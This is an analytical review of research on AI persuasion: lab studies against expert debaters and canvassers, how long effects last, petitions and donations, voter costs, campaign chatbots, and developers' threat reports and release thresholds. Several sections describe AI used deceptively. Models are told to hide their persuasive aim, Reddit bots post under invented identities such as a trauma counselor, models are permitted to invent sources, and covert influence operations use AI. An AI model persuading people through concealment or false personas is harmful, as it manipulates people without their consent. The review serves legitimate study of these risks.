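Hackenburg and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they counted only accurate claims, and persuadees could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. If a false claim persuades as well as a true one, counting only the true ones leaves out part of what changed people's minds. Mistakes in the automated fact-checking could also weaken the relationship. Some models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were much less accurate, but persuadees who cannot tell the difference have no way to favor the accurate ones.

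The throughput test is good evidence that the AI's lead over experts depends on how much and how fast it can write. The evidence that checkable claims are what persuades people is suggestive at best.

### Two ideas of a fair comparison

Commentators have interpreted the whole project differently because of the tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the findings definitive and writes that humans can match the models only under "artificial constraints" on the AI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models were the strongest persuaders in these studies. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, similarly writes that Study 2 boosted the humans and handicapped the AI until the two sides matched.

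Both descriptions treat speed and volume as part of the AI's ability, and there is a good case for this. An organization that uses a chatbot to persuade people has no reason to make it wait 92 seconds or stop after 51 words. A voter who changes her mind because she received six times as many arguments has still been persuaded. Recalling relevant facts and putting them into clear sentences within a second is also a skill, one that debaters spend years trying to acquire.

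On the other view, the unconstrained comparison measures typing speed as much as skill at arguing. A debater who writes 34 words a minute cannot present most of the case she has prepared, so her result may reveal little about the quality of that case. Formal debates limit speaking time for this reason. Harish Natarajan and Project Debater had equal time, and few people would have accepted the vote if one of them had spoken six times as long as the other. When the researchers equalized throughput, the AI's advantage over the best-prepared humans disappeared.

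The unconstrained result is the one a charity needs when deciding whether to staff its chat window with people or a model. The constrained result is more useful for judging whether models have found better arguments than humans, or better ways of putting them. It is also a better guide to situations where everyone's length is limited, such as a short text message or a two-minute speech.

The tie does not show that the two sides are equally skilled. The models' prompt told them to supply a lot of information, which may be a poor strategy for messages of 51 words. With a prompt designed for short replies, the constrained AI might have won. The debaters had spent hours working out how to use the little space they had, but they could not type while waiting or paste in text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed the humans compared with settings where they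 can use prepared answers.

Study 2 slowed the AI to human speed but did not test humans at the AI's speed. It could have done so by having the debaters write a few hundred passages beforehand, without help from a model, and choose among them during the conversation. If throughput explains all of the AI's advantage, debaters who can send 300 words at once should come close to 13.9 points. If they stay near 10, the models must also be better at selecting or adapting what they write.

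### Typed conversations between strangers

Debating in text favors the faster writer. In a spoken conversation, typing would no longer slow the debaters down, since people talk several times faster than 34 words a minute. The AI would lose most of its advantage in volume, because nobody can listen to 300 words in a second. Speech could also make rapport and the persuader's standing matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about how much these would help humans. They cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and an experiment in which attentive listening during video calls did not make people more persuasive. Neither result shows what would happen to the gap between humans and AI if both had to speak.

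The persuaders and the people they tried to persuade were also strangers who would not meet again. Much real-world persuasion comes from friends, colleagues or doctors, whom people have reasons to trust. The researchers acknowledge that the AI's lead over an unknown debater may not hold against someone the listener trusts.

The people being persuaded were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation before they knew its topic. This probably helped the AI more than the humans. Reading six replies of almost 300 words each takes effort, and someone who received them from a campaign could stop reading. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Linch likewise accepts that the models outperformed experts in these studies but calls the task narrow and the setting contrived.

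Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues introduce their work with contests such as elections and debating championships, where rivals compete for the same audience, but each persuadee in their experiments heard only one side. An opponent could have exposed false claims that persuadees did not recognize. But a human limited to 54 words per reply could have rebutted only a few of the AI's 37 claims, so making many claims might have helped the AI even more in direct competition. If both sides had used a model, much of the advantage might have canceled out. None of the four studies tested these cases, and an effect of 13.9 points on people who heard no reply can't be used to predict who would win such a contest.

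## Whether the effects last and change what people do

The persuadees who moved about 13 points toward the AI's position gave their second rating within minutes of the conversation. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked them for another rating, and 2,782 responded.

| | Effect right after (pp) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (pp) | Share remaining |
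|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 27% |

Most of the AI's effect had faded, and almost none of the humans' effect remained. The larger share remaining for the AI is weak evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer, because the later effects were very small. If the humans' later effect had been 1.0 point instead of 0.4, 14% of their original effect would have remained, about the same share as for the AI.

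News about Ukraine or the monarchy may have changed many people's views between the two surveys, but it reached the control group too, so it should not by itself create a difference between the groups. Dropout is a harder problem, because random assignment made the original groups alike but can't guarantee that the people who came back were alike. The four studies had 6,923 persuadees in total, including those in a separate donation experiment, so the follow-up probably missed a large share of the people who had discussed politics.

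Suppose half of the people the AI tried to persuade kept a shift of 4 points and the other half kept none, for a true remaining effect of 2 points. If people in the first half were twice as likely to return, the follow-up would show 2.7 points. That 0.7-point error could account for much of a 1.5-point lead, but not for the drop of 11 points.

The follow-up was also not preregistered, unlike the original studies, so the researchers could decide after seeing the data whom to include and how to treat people who had taken part in several conversations. Those choices could affect the 1.5-point lead, which would be more convincing if it were repeated in a preregistered study.

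Even a small lasting effect is evidence against the idea that the people being persuaded were only trying to please the researchers. A person answering a survey in September has no partner to be polite to, and she may not remember which side her partner took the previous winter. She is also unlikely to be repeating her last rating just to be consistent, because few people remember for five months what number they chose on a scale from 0 to 100. The 1.9 points that remained are therefore probably a real change of opinion.

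### What remained after a month or two

In earlier studies, more of the effect lasted, but the follow-ups came sooner. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o retained 36% of its effect after one month for participants' first conversation and 42% for their second.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people discussed an upcoming election with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to an online summary of the paper, roughly a third of the effect persisted after more than a month, close to the result for GPT-4o.

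These results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to about 0.1 points after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 1.9. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. A large temporary effect combined with a small lasting one would produce this pattern, and politeness could explain some of the temporary part.

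Reductions in conspiracy beliefs seem to last. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later.

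The topic may explain some of the difference. Someone who believes in a conspiracy because of a particular photograph loses that reason once she learns how the photograph came about, and she may not come across another within two months. Someone who has just become more open to higher immigration will keep hearing the case against it from politicians, newspapers and perhaps her family. During an election campaign, both sides spend money to get their arguments to voters.

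The studies also differed in design. Costello and colleagues' model answered a reason the person had given, while Hackenburg and colleagues' models were told to supply a lot of information, much of which people may have forgotten. Reporting the percentage of an effect that lasted can also make two studies look more different than they are. If conversations in both studies change opinion by a lasting 3 points, but politeness adds 1 point to the immediate rating in one and 6 in the other, the first study will report that 75% of the effect lasted and the second that 33% did. An experiment that randomly assigned people to discuss a conspiracy theory or a policy issue, and measured their opinions again after the same delay, would help separate the effect of the topic from the other differences.

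### Donations to Save the Children

A change of mind that fades within months can still matter if the person acts on it first. Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth study therefore measured how much people donated to charity. Each person being persuaded received a £1 bonus and, after a typed conversation of about ten minutes, could give any part of it to Save the Children.

The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which also supplied the canvassers for the third study. This time, they argued for a charity for which the firm's canvassers had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Their opponent was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves.

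Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the share of the bonus that people gave by 21.3 percentage points, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. Each point is worth one penny per persuadee, so the AI brought in about 15p more per conversation than the canvassers. These figures, a ratio of 3.2, come from the November version of the paper. The June version gave 17.2 and 6.4 points, a ratio of 2.7, and articles that describe the AI as "nearly three times" as effective are using those older figures.

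The ratio of the AI's effect to the canvassers' is much less certain than the difference between them. In the June version, the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points. The AI would be many times as effective as the canvassers if their true effect were near the bottom of that range, but less than twice as effective if it were near the top. The interval for the AI's lead was 6.4 to 15.1 points, well above zero.

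The AI persuaded more people to give and obtained larger gifts. In the June figures, the share of people who donated anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9p higher. Even if every additional donor had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6.0 points of the AI's 10.8-point lead in those figures, so the rest must have come from larger gifts.

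Persuadees also rated the AI higher on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, although its instructions covered only one of them. The largest difference, 15 points, was for helping people make a concrete plan to donate. These ratings don't establish that the AI used all seven, because people who had a good conversation may have rated everything about their partner favorably.

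The canvassers were raising money for a familiar cause this time, but they still had to type their appeals, and they were asking for part of a £1 bonus that the persuadee had just received. AppcoUK's real donors gave an average of £36.50 each of their own money. Someone who gives away 30p of an unexpected bonus might still refuse to set up a monthly payment, whoever asks.

About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable difference between the groups. A small difference could have gone undetected, but even if the effect had disappeared completely, Save the Children would keep the money already donated. The result would be more worrying for a charity that relies on monthly gifts, which donors can cancel once their enthusiasm fades.

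### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* compares attitudes and actions in the same people. In two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, 14,779 British adults talked with a model for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to persuade them to sign a real petition and not to reveal that aim. Each experiment used eight petitions, on subjects such as the voting system, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. The control group instead discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling.

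To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on the petition's own form and agree to receive emails from the organization behind it. Anyone who gave up partway did not count as having signed. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

Effects on other actions were mostly smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organization about 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They were also 11.3 points more likely to leave money they had raised with that organization instead of switching it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The evidence of persuasion was weakest in the only task that required sustained effort, which earned the organization 3p per click for up to 100 clicks. Participants made only 2.3 more clicks, and this effect was no longer significant when the petition on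 child poverty was excluded.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, from five models with three types of prompt each. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. It was 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

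Neither correlation is significant, but the samples have only 15 and eight data points. By a standard approximation, the 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79. The data therefore can't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

Better evidence comes from the prompt that told the model to supply many facts about the issue. This prompt had also changed attitudes most in the comparison of nineteen models. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the randomly chosen prompts. (A standard deviation measures how spread out people's ratings are.) But it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the randomly chosen prompts. In the second experiment, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures.

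| Strategy in the second experiment | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Ask for gradually stronger commitments | 20.6 |
| Supply facts about the issue | 16.2 |

In both experiments, versions that people said taught them more also changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. Because the attitude ratings were precise enough to correlate strongly with reported learning, it is less likely that noise in them hid a strong relationship with signing.

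The fact-heavy conversations still produced many signatures, and all eight strategies significantly increased signing. Some did so without significantly changing support for the petition. The strategies' effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 points, less than half the effect of the weakest strategy.

One reason for the mismatch is that attitudes changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. In a hypothetical case, one conversation moves 100 opponents of a petition from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale, but none of them signs. Another leaves 100 supporters at 90, but 30 of them sign because they were asked. Each measure would detect the effect of only one conversation.

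Part of this pattern could be an artifact of the scale, because supporters near the top have little room to move up. The researchers checked for this problem and report that it did not explain the difference between attitudes and actions. But their analysis of who changed was exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

Participants may also have signed to please the researchers. Politeness probably explains less of this effect than of a change in ratings, because giving a campaign group a real name and email address takes more commitment than moving a slider. Even a signature given out of politeness counts on the petition, whereas a rating given for that reason misrepresents the person's opinion. However, participants were in a paid study and were asked to sign right after the conversation, and that pressure may not carry over to ordinary life.

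### Stated votes in three elections

Voting is the political action that people worry about most, but no experiment described here observed it. Lin and colleagues came closest. Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they asked people to rate their preference between two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, and to say how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose if the election were held that day. Participants answered again after talking with a model that supported one of the candidates.

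Briefly talking with the model moved people in all three countries toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Lin and colleagues describe the effects on preference as larger than those typically observed for video advertisements. The effects on stated vote choice were:

| Election | Candidate the model supported | Increase in share who would vote for that candidate (pp, 95% interval) |
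|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

Each figure is a comparison with people who talked with a model supporting the other candidate, so the effects include persuasion in both directions. For example, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points during the pro-Harris conversations, but the effect is 3.1 points because the pro-Trump conversations also reduced her support somewhat. A campaign whose chatbot talks to people who would otherwise hear from nobody should expect an effect closer to 2.1 points.

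The effects may be smaller in the United States because voters knew more about Trump and Harris or because most had made up their minds, but the three experiments also differed in timing and design. The analysis of how Americans said they would vote was also exploratory.

Making the model avoid facts and evidence reduced the pro-Poilievre effect in Canada by 6.9 points, but it did not significantly reduce the effect for Carney or for either Polish candidate. A stated vote can therefore respond to information much as an attitude does, and it may not be a good substitute for a real vote if actions respond to information less.

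Lin and colleagues also found signs that models can mobilize voters. In the United States, supporters of either candidate were about 2 points more likely to say they would vote after hearing from a model that backed their candidate than after hearing from one that backed the opponent. The typical participant had already said they were 100% certain to vote. Among those who were less certain, the increase was 4.0 points for Trump's supporters and 5.2 for Harris's.

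This resembles the petition result, in which opponents changed their opinions and supporters acted. But the model had different instructions for supporters and opponents, so the pattern may partly reflect those instructions. The evidence for mobilization was also weaker in the other elections. With the standard prompt, neither Canadian candidate's supporters became significantly more likely to vote, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's did.

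All of these results measure how people said they would vote, minutes after a conversation. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them and that the effects might not appear in real political settings. People may also change their minds again before election day, or not vote. If the effect on stated votes faded as much as the effect on attitudes did, a 3-point effect would shrink to about 1 point after a month.

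### Predicting actions from attitudes

A large effect on attitudes is some evidence that a conversation can also affect behavior. On average, the petition conversations increased both support and signatures. The AI also outperformed canvassers from the same firm, by 5.9 points on political attitudes and 14.7 points on donations. These were different tasks with different prompts, so the results do not establish that the persuader who changes attitudes more will always change behavior more. They do make it less likely that the AI's lead over people is limited to rating scales.

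Attitude scores are much less useful for choosing between two ways of using the same model. A campaign that compared several prompts by their effect on attitudes would probably have picked the fact-heavy one, which collected the fewest signatures in the second petition experiment. To find the prompt that collected the most, the campaign would have needed to count signatures in its test.

A given change in attitude also doesn't produce a fixed change in behavior. The fact-heavy prompt in the first petition experiment raised support by 0.20 standard deviations and signing by about 12 points. The conversations in the second experiment raised support by only 0.15 standard deviations, but they raised signing by almost 20 points. How many people act depends on how many already agree, how much time, effort or money the action takes, and whether someone asks them to act.

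The delay before the action also matters. People who see a petition form at the end of a chat can sign it before the effect fades. For a vote several months later, the 1.9 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up are a better starting point than the 12.9 points measured right after the conversation, though both figures measure agreement rather than votes.

Researchers could directly test whether a conversation with a model can make people more likely to vote weeks later, because American states keep records of who voted. An experiment could randomly assign people to a political or a neutral conversation several weeks before an election, then use those records to compare turnout in the two groups. It could not show whom people voted for, since ballots are secret.

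## Reach and cost outside paid studies

An experiment that checks turnout records would still start with people who had agreed to talk to a chatbot. The closest thing to a test on people who had not agreed is an undisclosed experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Users of r/changemyview mark a reply that changed their view with a "delta". The forum has about 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

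From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum. Willison writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments. Some accounts used invented identities, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counselor. The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in late April 2025, in a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

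The team's draft paper used deltas to measure success. It found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as those by human users, Live Science reports. If, hypothetically, one human comment in 40 earned a delta, only 7.5% to 15% of the AI comments would have earned one. The human comments came from ordinary unpaid users, who had less reason to try hard than the paid persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

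The team never published the paper, so other researchers can't check how it matched the AI comments with human ones. The accounts commented mainly on new posts, while the posters were still reading replies, which could have raised the accounts' score regardless of what the comments said. The accounts also used invented identities. A reader may give weight to a trauma counselor's experience, which most human users can't truthfully claim. The draft's result therefore combines the effect of the arguments with the effect of lying about who was making them.

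People who post on r/changemyview are also unusual in having asked to hear objections. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, so automated accounts could have awarded some of the deltas, and other people's chatbots could have written some of the "human" comments. The team that posted the AI comments wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have produced them, but users may have suspected it without saying so.

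The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. They filed a complaint with the university and asked it not to publish the results because they feared that publication would encourage more such experiments. The team had also falsely told the model in its instructions that the Reddit users had given informed consent, iAfrica reports. Liu and colleagues told the models in their quiz something similar, but their participants had at least signed up for a study.

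The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. In a statement quoted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2025), they argued that the topic was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They also said the findings could help platforms defend against manipulation. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the moderators said the team later changed its approach without consulting the committee again. The university promised to investigate, review how it assesses such studies, and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. 404 Media reports that Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands.

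People who don't know about an experiment won't try to please the researchers, but they also can't consent to it. As a compromise, a forum could agree to the experiment in advance and tell its members that some accounts belong to an AI, without saying which. Members might then read every comment more warily, which would make the test less realistic.

### From a message to an action

The Zurich accounts wrote to people who were already looking for an argument. A political campaign has to find people and get them to respond before it can persuade anyone. For example, a hypothetical campaign might text a million voters and have a chatbot answer everyone who replies.

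| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The message reaches the voter, who reads it | 60% | 600,000 |
| The voter replies | 2% | 12,000 |
| The voter stays for several minutes | 25% | 3,000 |
| The conversation wins the voter over | 10% | 300 |
| The change lasts until election day | 20% | 60 |
| The voter acts on it at the polls | 50% | 30 |

The campaign gains 30 votes from a million messages. Most of the loss occurs because only 2% of readers reply. A chatbot twice as persuasive would produce 60 votes, while raising the reply rate to 10% would produce 150. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was less than twice as persuasive as elite debaters, so replacing debaters with AI would less than double the votes gained if nothing else changed.

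AI makes a larger difference to the amount of work. The 3,000 longer conversations would take people 700 hours at 14 minutes each, the typical length in those experiments, but a chatbot could hold them all in one evening.

In practice, the steps affect each other. Voters who answer a political text may be supporters who need no persuading or opponents who want to argue, so an effect measured on paid volunteers may not apply to them. The campaign could also skip persuasion and remind supporters to vote. The petition experiments suggest that this may be a better use of the conversation.

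### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of getting people into such conversations. They first compared chatbots with video in two surveys of Americans. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting the same policy. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. There was no detectable difference between the chatbot presenting itself as an AI and as a human. In the other survey, which covered three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

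The researchers then calculated:

*cost per persuaded voter = cost per viewing or conversation / lasting effect*

| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, with ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with Meta ads offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
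| Chatbot, with people recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The journal version gives a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots, which Simon cites as evidence that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory. A "persuaded voter" here means one additional supporter of a policy about a month later, who won't necessarily vote differently.

The chatbots' apparent advantage depends on how much of each effect would persist outside a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how well a YouTube ad would work on people who hadn't been told to pay attention. The median answer was 14% of the survey effect, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1%, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would persist.

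If ads keep 14% of their survey effect, the median answer, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. They become cheaper than every chatbot option once they keep more than about 2%. If chatbots kept half of their effect, their cost would double to between $96 and $148. Chatbots may lose less of their effect than ads, because someone who clicks on an ad and starts typing is already attentive, whereas a YouTube viewer may look away. But Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through Meta, so chatbots are unlikely to keep their whole effect. The estimates therefore don't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

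The $53 estimate also counts people who wrote only one message, while the typical survey participant wrote four. The paid Meta ads led to 102 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message, but the user wrote two or more in only 73 of them. Counting only those 73 raises the cost to about $73 per conversation.

The ad reached 8,253 people and led to these 73 conversations, a rate of less than 1%. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. YouTube estimates that a month of video ads could reach 42 million people, which would yield 21,000 persuaded voters on the researchers' assumptions. Per person who sees an ad, the two methods are almost equal, at 0.044% for the chatbot and 0.05% for the video, because the chatbot persuades a much larger share of the people who talk to it but very few people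 do. Reaching all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 American users would produce only 5,500 persuaded voters.

Running the model cost only about five cents per conversation, and nearly all the remaining cost was for recruiting people. Cheaper models would hardly lower the estimated cost per persuaded voter, but more persuasive ones could. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, three of the same researchers found that newer models outperformed campaign ads. A model with twice the lasting effect would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but it would not lead more people to start a conversation.

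### Whether cheap persuasion leads to mass influence

Simon sees attention as a bigger obstacle than persuasiveness and argues that changing an existing opinion is harder still. AI can produce any number of arguments, but it doesn't give voters more time to read them. Friends, party loyalties and years of experience also support established opinions, and one conversation doesn't remove that support. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured declined sharply within months, which is consistent with this.

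Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of the argument. They cite research showing that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is to each viewer. Suppose one message persuades 2% of its readers and another persuades 1%. If the second reaches 100 times as many people, it persuades 50 times as many. They add that platforms may keep automated accounts out by verifying users, and that few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes in such a conversation.

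But some organizations already have people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that some of those conversations are about politics. A company that controls a popular chatbot doesn't need to buy ads to start a conversation. It could influence public debate by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the model. People may also return to the same chatbot many times, but nobody knows whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect, because nearly all experiments measure the effect of only one conversation.

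Influence could also become more concentrated among wealthy organizations that use AI to replace professional persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion might instead help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. Which effect is larger depends on what limits each group now. A small charity that can't afford canvassers would benefit from a chatbot, but a large charity could still buy more ads to bring people to its own chatbot.

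Fraud can be profitable with few victims. Suppose a scammer pays $3.68 per conversation, the cost of the unpaid Meta ads, and cheats one person in 1,000. Each victim then costs $3,680 to find, so the scam is profitable if the average victim loses more than that. A political campaign with the same success rate would pay $3,680 per vote. Fraud has historically needed many workers to write to potential victims, and a persuasive model removes much of that need. Simon's argument about attention is therefore strongest for elections, where success depends on persuading large numbers of people.

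Rival campaigns can both use chatbots. If each wins 300 voters from the other, neither gains overall, but a campaign that stops while its rival continues loses 300 voters. Both therefore have a reason to keep paying, which benefits the companies that supply the models.

A rival can also attack the chatbot's credibility instead of answering its arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party made it less persuasive than a neutral message did. Such warnings might protect people from propaganda, but in this study they made participants less receptive to a correction.

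### Chatbots in the 2026 American campaigns

Political campaigns have begun to use chatbots for the kind of conversation that researchers test. A Republican strategist quoted in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) said that a person almost always writes the first text message and a chatbot takes over when the voter replies. One supplier, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. It had reached roughly half that number by July.

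In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, a political group aligned with the Democrats hired Convos to text more than a million voters, which led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks (Deseret News, 2026). Another supplier, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Both companies had about one conversation for every 100 voters or texts, close to the reply rate in the invented example. Vector Political also says that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which would mean it has long conversations with 0.5 to 2% of the people it contacts.

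These numbers come from companies selling the service, and they measure use rather than persuasion. Chris Taylor, the candidate Convos supported in Wisconsin, won by a large margin, but there was no comparison group to show how she would have done without the chatbot. Even if all 10,000 conversations had the 13-point immediate effect from Chen and colleagues' survey, they would have added only about 1,300 supporters. The companies could measure the effect by randomly leaving some voters off the contact list and surveying both groups later.

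Some people in the industry doubt that texting is the right place for chatbots. Jessica Alter, who runs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. Others worry about deception or false answers. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Such labels may not reduce persuasion much, since Chen and colleagues' chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI.

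Campaigns also use AI to make videos. Ken Paxton, a candidate in the Texas Senate race, released one that showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that such ads are flooding television and social media and that experts fear they will further reduce trust in institutions. The experiments on conversations can't be used to estimate the effect of these videos because viewers can't question or argue with them.

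### What developers' threat reports show

AI developers publish reports about people who use their models for covert propaganda. The developers often rate an operation on the Breakout Scale, which describes how far its content has spread. Category One means activity on one platform with no sign of spreading further. Category Two means activity on several platforms without reaching authentic communities, and Category Three means activity on several platforms with some signs of a real audience.

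OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, and the other criticized American tariffs and technology policy. Neither seems to have attracted much genuine engagement, and OpenAI rated the second group Category One. OpenAI has a stake in how people see these campaigns, because they targeted the data centers its industry needs and may have been linked to false claims about ChatGPT.

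OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate Russian operation involving a supposed research institute whose website used copied articles to look respectable. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere. The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site, but these typically received few views. Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

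Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026, according to WDBO. Four of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show how differently such groups use a model:

| Operation | What Claude helped produce | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters | Software for about 1,000 fake accounts, and rewritten news | Millions of views on the operator's own dashboard, which Anthropic could not verify (Category Two) |
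| Russian state media | Articles and broadcast text | Publication by established outlets, including one post with about 2,000 views |
| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, fake personas and articles in several languages | Posts by sympathetic channels on several platforms (Category Three) |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Matching videos on several channels, but no sign of a wider audience (Category Three) |

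The Malaysian figures are especially hard to interpret because the platform let its operator choose how many artificial views an account received, so some or all of the recorded views may have come from fake accounts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's ratings aren't fully comparable. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three despite finding no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos, while OpenAI uses that category for operations with some sign of reaching real people.

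In the Russian state media case, the outlets already had an audience, so their staff only needed Claude to help them produce more. The covert networks had plenty of material but few confirmed readers, which fits Simon's view that attention is the main obstacle. Most of these operations used AI to write posts and articles or to organize their work, not to hold the long conversations that persuaded people in experiments.

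Neither company measured whether anyone who saw the material changed their mind. A false story can get a million real views without persuading anyone, and may leave no public trace if it persuades a few people in a private chat. Developers also see only the operations they detect on their own services. OpenAI has found signs that Chinese operators favor models they can run on their own computers, where no outside company can monitor their use. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such operations are or how often they succeed.

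## Developers' own persuasion tests and risk thresholds

Threat reports describe misuse that has already happened. Developers have also tried to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it. For 16 months, OpenAI had a rule that would have blocked the release of a model with a high enough persuasion rating.

### Anthropic's test of written arguments

In April 2024, Anthropic published an early study of this kind, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote one claim on each side. For each of the 56 claims, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, and the most persuasive author earned a bonus. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length from four prompts, including one that asked for logical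 reasoning and one that let the model make up facts and sources.

Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated the claim again. Three people read each argument, and 3,832 people took part.

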